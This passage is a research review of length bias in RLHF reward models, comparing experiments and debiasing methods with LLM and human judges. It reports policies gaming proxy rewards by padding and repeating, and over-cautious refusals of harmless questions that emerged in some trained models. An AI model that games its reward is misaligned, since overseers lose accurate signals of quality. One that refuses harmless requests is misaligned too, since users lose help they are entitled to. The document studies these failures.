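*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) reports a close but not exact replication of the experiment, with a different result. Kim and Seo used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and set the reward to the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. They trained for up to 5,000 steps, while Singhal and colleagues generally stopped after 150 to 200. They measured quality with Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model.

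Starling's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell for the rest of training as answers kept getting longer. The early rise matches Singhal and colleagues' findings, and Kim and Seo suggest that a length-only reward works only at first. The table shows results for policies trained on prompts from Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 judged their answers on AlpacaEval and also determined which sentences were relevant.

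| Reward used in training | Average length | Win rate | Repetition | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 126 tokens | 15.9% | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| Length only | 351 tokens | 16.9% | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| Length times a repetition penalty | 285 tokens | 20.3% | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 186 tokens | 19.1% | 0.10 | 85.0% |
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 213 tokens | 28.0% | 0.11 | 83.1% |
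| Starling, 34 billion parameters | 220 tokens | 29.1% | 0.08 | 85.3% |

The length-only reward raised the win rate by one point, whereas Starling raised it by 13 points with much shorter answers. A policy therefore learns much from a strong reward model that it does not learn from length alone. The length-only policy also repeated itself far more than any other, even though Kim and Seo used a KL penalty. That penalty may have been too weak for a reward with no upper limit.

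Length did better on the paper's second benchmark, Vicuna-Bench, where the length-only policy beat the starting model 67.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the policy trained with the OpenAssistant reward model and 73.8% for the one trained with UltraRM. Kim and Seo take this as a reminder that LLM judges favor wordy answers.

When they trained on AlpacaFarm's prompts instead, the length-only reward again did almost nothing, raising the win rate from 23.2% to 24.1%. Multiplying it by the repetition penalty, the share of three-word sequences that are unique, raised the win rate to 41.6%. Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, raised it to 44.0%. So a reward that measured only length and repetition achieved almost 90% of Starling's gain, at least according to GPT-4. On Anthropic's prompts, the same reward achieved a third of Starling's gain.

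The share of the gain that a length-only reward can reproduce therefore depends on the prompts, the judge, the reward model and how long training lasts. Singhal and colleagues measured this share under conditions that favored the length-only reward, with weak reward models, short training runs and a sensible target length.

### Newer reward models

Length explains less about the choices of newer reward models. On *RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models, Kim and Seo's word count identified the better answer 52.2% of the time, while Starling did so 85.1% of the time. The test's developers chose pairs in which the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter, so Starling must have learned other features. Training with Starling still lengthened the policy's answers from 126 tokens to 220.

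*PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model scored the longest answer highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* reports correlations between 0.27 and 0.37 for reward models whose developers had tried to remove length bias. These figures are well below the 0.72 from Singhal and colleagues, who compared answers to the same question. Pooling different questions usually weakens a correlation, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

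Training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A method that reduces the reward for long answers raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 at almost the original length, so a large gain did not require longer answers. The training algorithm may also cause part of the growth in such experiments. *What Broke & Why* traces one case of answers getting longer without benefit to how the algorithm averages over tokens, and recommends changing the averaging rather than the reward.

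Larger developers have had similar trouble. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, says that correcting the reward model's length bias before training often failed to prevent length bias during training. The developers had to monitor length throughout and recalibrate the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit that bias.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes an unusually clear case of a reward that wrongly favored longer answers. The reward is a simple classifier trained to distinguish model-written "expert" answers from a policy's answers using eight features, including length. The expert answers averaged 532 tokens, but the classifier gave length a positive weight, and the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against it grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then, the classifier almost always rated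 the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert answers.

The classifier was meant to recognize answers like the experts', so it was plainly wrong to keep scoring longer answers higher at 1,480 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the policy beat the original Qwen model 58.1% of the time, down from 79.0% before this training. When Wiliński and colleagues kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%. The runaway growth appeared only when they started from a model already trained to imitate the experts, so including length in a reward does not always cause it.

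### When people judge the policies

Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated raters may themselves be biased toward longer answers. The longest-of-eight results show that the raters didn't judge answers by length alone, but people might still disagree with their judgments.

Some of the gains in Singhal and colleagues' table might disappear with human raters, for ordinary RLHF as well as for the length-only reward. This happened in *AlpacaFarm*, whose developers trained a policy on simulated preferences and compared both it and the starting model with an OpenAI model. Simulated raters gave the trained policy a win rate of 46.8% and the starting model 36.7%, but human raters gave them 43% and 44%. A policy trained on human preferences reached 55% with human raters, so people could recognize an improvement when there was one.

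None of these experiments had people judge a policy trained on length alone. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model whose scores closely followed length. Within 60 training steps, the policy's answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained another copy against PrefBERT, their own small reward model, which compares an answer with a reference. GPT-4 and four of the researchers then rated answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers did not see which model had written each answer.

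| Model | Average length | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 194 words | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained on the length-correlated reward | 710 words | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | 258 words | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the 710-word answers above the untrained model's, but people rated them well below. Anyone relying on GPT-4's ratings would have judged this training run a success. People's low ratings are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that raters use length as a shortcut for judging quality, at least for answers this long, because such raters should have liked them.

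The human ratings have weaknesses. The raters had developed PrefBERT, and they could have recognized a 710-word answer by its length even though the models' names were hidden. Many of the long answers probably broke off at the token limit, which would make them look unfinished, and Li and colleagues mention incompleteness among the complaints. The ratings were also divided. On one of the three datasets, a collection of everyday instructions, the long answers had a lower average rating than the untrained model's answers, but people gave 47.5% of the long answers a 4 or 5, compared with 30% of the untrained model's.

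## Training after length has been removed from the reward

If answers grow only because the reward model overvalues length, people should like the shorter answers from a policy trained without length in the reward at least as much as the old policy's longer ones. If people value what the extra length adds, they should like the shorter answers less.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. People might reject shorter answers because useful detail is missing, or because they like long answers regardless of content, as the rater-shortcut explanation predicts. The method might also have damaged something unrelated to length.

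One of the few tests with human judges was successful. *Loose lips sink ships* trained a small second model alongside the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discarded it before reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on removing biases from preference training, report that people preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Its answers were also shorter. The original study gives no margin of error, but if the result holds, ordinary training had made answers longer than people needed.

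LLM judges decided nearly all the other comparisons. A judge that favors length will mark down a shorter answer even if it omits nothing of value.

### Balanced data and separate outputs

A developer can balance the training data by dropping pairs until the longer answer wins as often as it loses. In 1,000 typical WebGPT pairs, the longer answer wins 557 times and loses 443 times, so the developer has to drop at least 114 pairs. After that, counting words no longer helps the reward model predict the winner.

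When Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell about nine points, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Length alone predicts only 55.7% of the choices, so losing it should have lowered accuracy by about six points. Balancing probably did some other damage too, and the drop may therefore overstate how much the model relied on length. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) lost only 3.2 points when they tried the same method on the same data.

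Lower accuracy is not necessarily harm, either. If raters chose some of the long answers by shortcut, a reward model that stops predicting those choices has improved. The trained policies are a better test, and Singhal and colleagues had simulated raters compare them with policies from ordinary RLHF:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost by balancing | Correlation of reward with length | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
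|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 8.9 points | 0.72 → −0.13 | none reported |
| Stack Exchange | 8.1 points | 0.55 → −0.09 | 57% |
| RLCD | 6.9 points | 0.67 → 0.62 | 44% |

On Stack Exchange, balancing led to shorter answers that won more often, as one would expect if the reward for length had been a mistake. On RLCD, the policy lost, but balancing had hardly changed how the reward model scored length, so removing length from the reward can't explain the loss.

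With GPT-4o as the judge, Bu and colleagues' balanced policy won 25% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model, so balancing did much more than cancel the length drift.

ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the length output to follow length and the quality output to have no correlation with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output. ODIN's policies scored higher than ordinary policies whose answers were equally long. Bu and colleagues built their own version, which roughly tied with the ordinary policy (28% wins, 31% losses) with answers that were a fifth shorter.

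The best evidence that removing length also removes something valuable comes from the same study by Bu and colleagues. On prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, both balancing and separate outputs more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. Some increase was inevitable, because any reward model that stops favoring length will get more of these prompts wrong. It should make up for this by doing better where the shorter answer won, but these reward models became less accurate overall.

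Such a loss is avoidable, however. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* splits its test pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. One ordinary reward model was right 81% of the time when it was and 57% of the time when it was not. The paper's correction fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then removes the reward model's correlation with that curve. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this changed overall accuracy by less than a point.

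Bu and colleagues' own solution was to add ODIN's length output back to the reward, with a weight that depends on the question. The reward can then favor a long answer to a request for an overview but not to a yes-or-no question. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policy beat the ordinary one 37% to 28%, with answers that were 13% shorter. This is only one run with an LLM judge, but it fits the idea that people want only some of the added length.

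### Subtracting length from the score

A length penalty is simpler. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token or character, though choosing the amount is hard. In the earlier worked example, each token added 0.00229 points to the reward and the average answer grew by 143 tokens. A penalty of 0.001 points per token would reduce that growth to 81 tokens, while a penalty of 0.003 would make answers 44 tokens shorter than before training.

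Reward models also use different scales, so a penalty that suits one can be far too strong or too weak for another. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used eight reward models to rank 184 chatbots and compared the results with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking. Applying the same length penalty to all eight brought most of their rankings closer to AlpacaEval's, but it lowered one reward model's correlation from 0.89 to 0.72 and left another's unchanged.

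Their alternative is to calibrate the scores after training. They score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length, and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. If 100-word answers average two points and 200-word answers average three, every 200-word answer loses one point relative to every 100-word answer.

Calibration requires no new data or retraining, but it assumes that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. If the better-content explanation is right, that assumption is false. If detailed answers to questions like the one about milk usually deserve higher scores than terse ones, calibration removes that difference. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve for such cases, but a developer would need to know how much to subtract.

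Calibration raised accuracy on *RewardBench* by about three points, averaged across 33 reward models. The longer answer is better only about half the time on this test, so a reward model that favors length can gain accuracy by losing that preference. DPO training on answers labeled by the calibrated reward models gives a more useful result. Ordinary DPO lowered one Llama model's average score on eight benchmarks with definite right answers from 62.7 to 60.5, while DPO with calibrated labels lowered it to 61.9. Removing length from the reward therefore did not reduce average accuracy compared with ordinary DPO and may have prevented some of the loss, though accuracy could still have fallen on a single benchmark.

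### The verdict depends on the judge

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both of these corrections with their own. They look for neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, such as exclamation marks. When the model scores an answer, they hold those neurons at their median values. This affects less than 2% of the neurons. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after DPO training with one of the reward models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

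| Reward used to label answers | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,368 characters | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| With length penalty | 1,881 characters | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Calibrated | 1,929 characters | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| With neurons held fixed | 2,345 characters | 39.5% | 51.2% |

In all four combinations of language model and reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tried, the length penalty made the model better by one measure and worse by the other. Holding neurons fixed improved both scores here but barely shortened the answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) treats the length-controlled win rate as the one that matters. Its results were similarly split, with its method scoring best on that rate but not on the raw win rate.

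Neither the raw score nor the length-controlled score can show whether removing length did harm, because padding can raise the raw score and the length-controlled score can discount useful detail. *BA-DPO* (2026) draws no conclusion from a slightly lower score for its own, shorter answers, because the judge ranked the larger models exactly in order of answer length.

Comparisons with people's choices would help, but there are few. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs meant to counteract biases such as a preference for length. Its disagreement with the human majority about length then fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about three of the 89 rewritten pairs.

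### Length drift without a separate reward model

Park and colleagues built a length penalty into DPO. Their loss for a winning answer w and a losing answer l is

−log logistic( β log(π(w)/π_start(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_start(l)) + α(|w| − |l|) )

where |w| and |l| are the lengths in tokens. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose α is 0.01. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the length term already supplies half a point of its lead, and the policy learns less from the pair. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the term counts half a point against it, and the policy has to learn more.

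With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-regularized policies had win rates almost 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarization than ordinary DPO policies whose answers were equally long. But this comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Park and colleagues got ordinary policies with answers that short by using a β of 0.5, which limits everything a policy might learn, not just length.

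At the same β, regularization made little difference to the win rate in dialogue. In summarization at β = 0.05, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call this drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Either GPT-4's bias toward length or missing detail in the summaries could explain the drop.

The dialogue run in which the ordinary policy's win rate peaked early is more persuasive. The regularized policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary policy, with answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write more and then fails to pick up subtler features of good answers.

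Answers also grow longer under DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so a fault in that model can't be the only cause of length drift. DPO's implicit reward may overvalue length in the same way, or DPO may be amplifying a slight preference that raters really have.

Training in several rounds can make length bias worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO model's implicit reward to label new answers for the next round. The answers labeled as winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, whereas winners and losers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, have nearly the same length. With a suitable length penalty, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers. The paper suggests that the bias comes from human annotators who favor verbose answers, but a model produced these labels.

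The strength of the correction varies widely in DPO too. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), Park and colleagues' method made the answers of a model trained in several rounds only 6% shorter, and an ordinary length penalty made them 1% shorter. In *BA-DPO*, Park and colleagues' method removed 77% to 89% of the tokens that DPO had added, but the policy ended up preferring the shorter answer.

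### When a length penalty makes a model confidently wrong

To test a length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the best current reward models. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They trained four models with each penalty.

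They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions. It had to answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right. Another 1,000 questions were multiple choice.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer to ordinary prompts | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Trivia answers correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
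| Right answer given more confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the heavier penalty, the models were wrong more often, slightly more confident, and worse at detecting their own errors. Their multiple-choice accuracy held up, so they had not become less capable at everything. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. The researchers found no significant change in how often a model abandoned its answer when a user challenged it.

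Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty trained the policy to gain reward by sounding confident instead of by writing more. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer, and reward models tend to give answers containing them lower scores anyway. In *One Bias After Another*, five reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking the correct answer when it began with such a phrase. A policy can therefore shorten its answers by cutting these phrases without losing reward.

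That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from additional wrong answers, which dropping hedges would not cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the trained models relied more on sounding confident or refused more questions.

The experiment is better evidence against forcing answers below their original length than against removing the growth that training adds. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, perhaps because answers could not exceed 256 tokens during training. The lighter penalty brought the average back to about its starting length, and the harm at that setting was small enough to be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only with the heavier penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's.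 Even at that setting, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy was trained with a length penalty, but its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The policy had drifted into over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty does not prevent.

### Why a fixed test set misses the problem

None of the 30 works surveyed by Lamparth and colleagues reported enough to show that its method had succeeded. Five had at least one result in which quality fell, although two of those results come from the survey's own retests. Twelve showed that trained policies had improved but did not check whether another bias had replaced the old one. The other 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on a trained policy's quality. None measured how confident the trained policies had become.

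Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show whether training with the reward model will succeed, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome of training also depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, which the test set doesn't capture.

Suppose a corrected reward model ignores length but gives one point for being right and two for sounding sure. If the starting model always sounds sure, its right answers score three and its wrong ones two, so training makes right answers more common. If another starting model sounds sure only when it is wrong, the same reward model, with the same test score, gives its wrong answers two points and its right ones one, so training makes wrong answers more common.

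Lamparth and colleagues also found the problem in practice when they retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. Across a mixed set of questions, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question, and among 64 answers to each question, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers on the mixed set, while all five favored longer answers on math problems. When one reward model picked the best of 64 math solutions, calibration lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

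A correction made inside the reward model worked better. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates wordy answers from concise ones and removes it. This reduced the average correlation among answers to the same question from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

### How current reward models stand

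The uncorrected reward models in that retest had only weak preferences about length. These are the correlations between reward and length among answers to the same question:

| Reward model | Open-ended questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | 0.03 |

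Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72 for reward and answer length. By this measure, the four newer models have no length bias on math problems. On open-ended questions, the three Skywork models score longer answers slightly higher, and AllenAI's model scores shorter ones slightly higher.

However, a weak correlation with length does not rule out errors caused by length. In a test on math problems, *One Bias After Another* used a language model to lengthen correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then paired both versions with wrong solutions of about 184 words. Lengthening the solutions changed how often each of the five reward models picked the correct one. Several of the newer models, which penalize wordiness, sometimes preferred a wrong solution to a long correct one. The paper attributes this to developers overcorrecting when they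 selected training data to remove the preference for length.

RM-Bench, another test, pairs correct and incorrect answers written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well whichever answer had more of it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, list published scores, including these:

| Reward model | Correct answer longer or more formatted | Same style | Wrong answer longer or more formatted |
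|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The last model has the least bias, with a gap of four points between the outer columns. Two much larger models do no better than chance, or only slightly better, when the wrong answer has more style. Skywork's developers selected 26 million preference pairs for most of these models, but the smallest still has a gap of 36 points. Good data seem to help most when the model is capable enough to judge the content.

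Corrections applied afterward often overshoot on this test. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, calibration raised one reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80% when the wrong answer had more style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the correct answer did. Holding neurons fixed changed both figures by less than one percentage point, so it avoided overshooting mainly because it had almost no effect.

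In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues try to teach reward models to treat length as something a user may ask for instead of a sign of quality. They add length instructions to questions in the training data and train the reward model to judge which of two versions of a question an answer fits better. For example, a 26-word answer about freezing milk fits the plain question better than the same question with a limit of fewer than ten words. Cai and colleagues report shorter answers, higher win rates and closer adherence to length instructions.

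Wang and colleagues keep the original training pairs but change how much each one counts. They estimate how extra weight on a pair would affect each column of RM-Bench, then retrain with weights chosen to narrow the gap. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% in comparisons where the wrong answer had more style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% in those where the correct answer did. Accuracy on a separate test, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

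Wang and colleagues also tested whether weights based only on length would work as well. They set the weights from the difference in word count, kept the overall scale the same, and retrained the reward model. It scored 72.0% when the wrong answer had more style but only 46.3% when the correct answer did, so it now favored short, plain answers. It also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They ran this test only once, and they acknowledge that gentler weights might have worked better. Word count explained only about 5% of the variation in the weights from their full method, so those weights depended on much more than length.

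Even so, the method reduced the influence of some useful training data. In 2,112 pairs, raters or models had rejected a short refusal in favor of a full answer. The longer answer had won because it answered the question, but the method cut these pairs to about a quarter of their normal weight. As a result, the reward model often preferred a refusal to a helpful answer when a harmless question merely sounded alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the helpful answer was also the longer or more formatted one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. It rose to 83.0% after Wang and colleagues restored the pairs to their normal weight.
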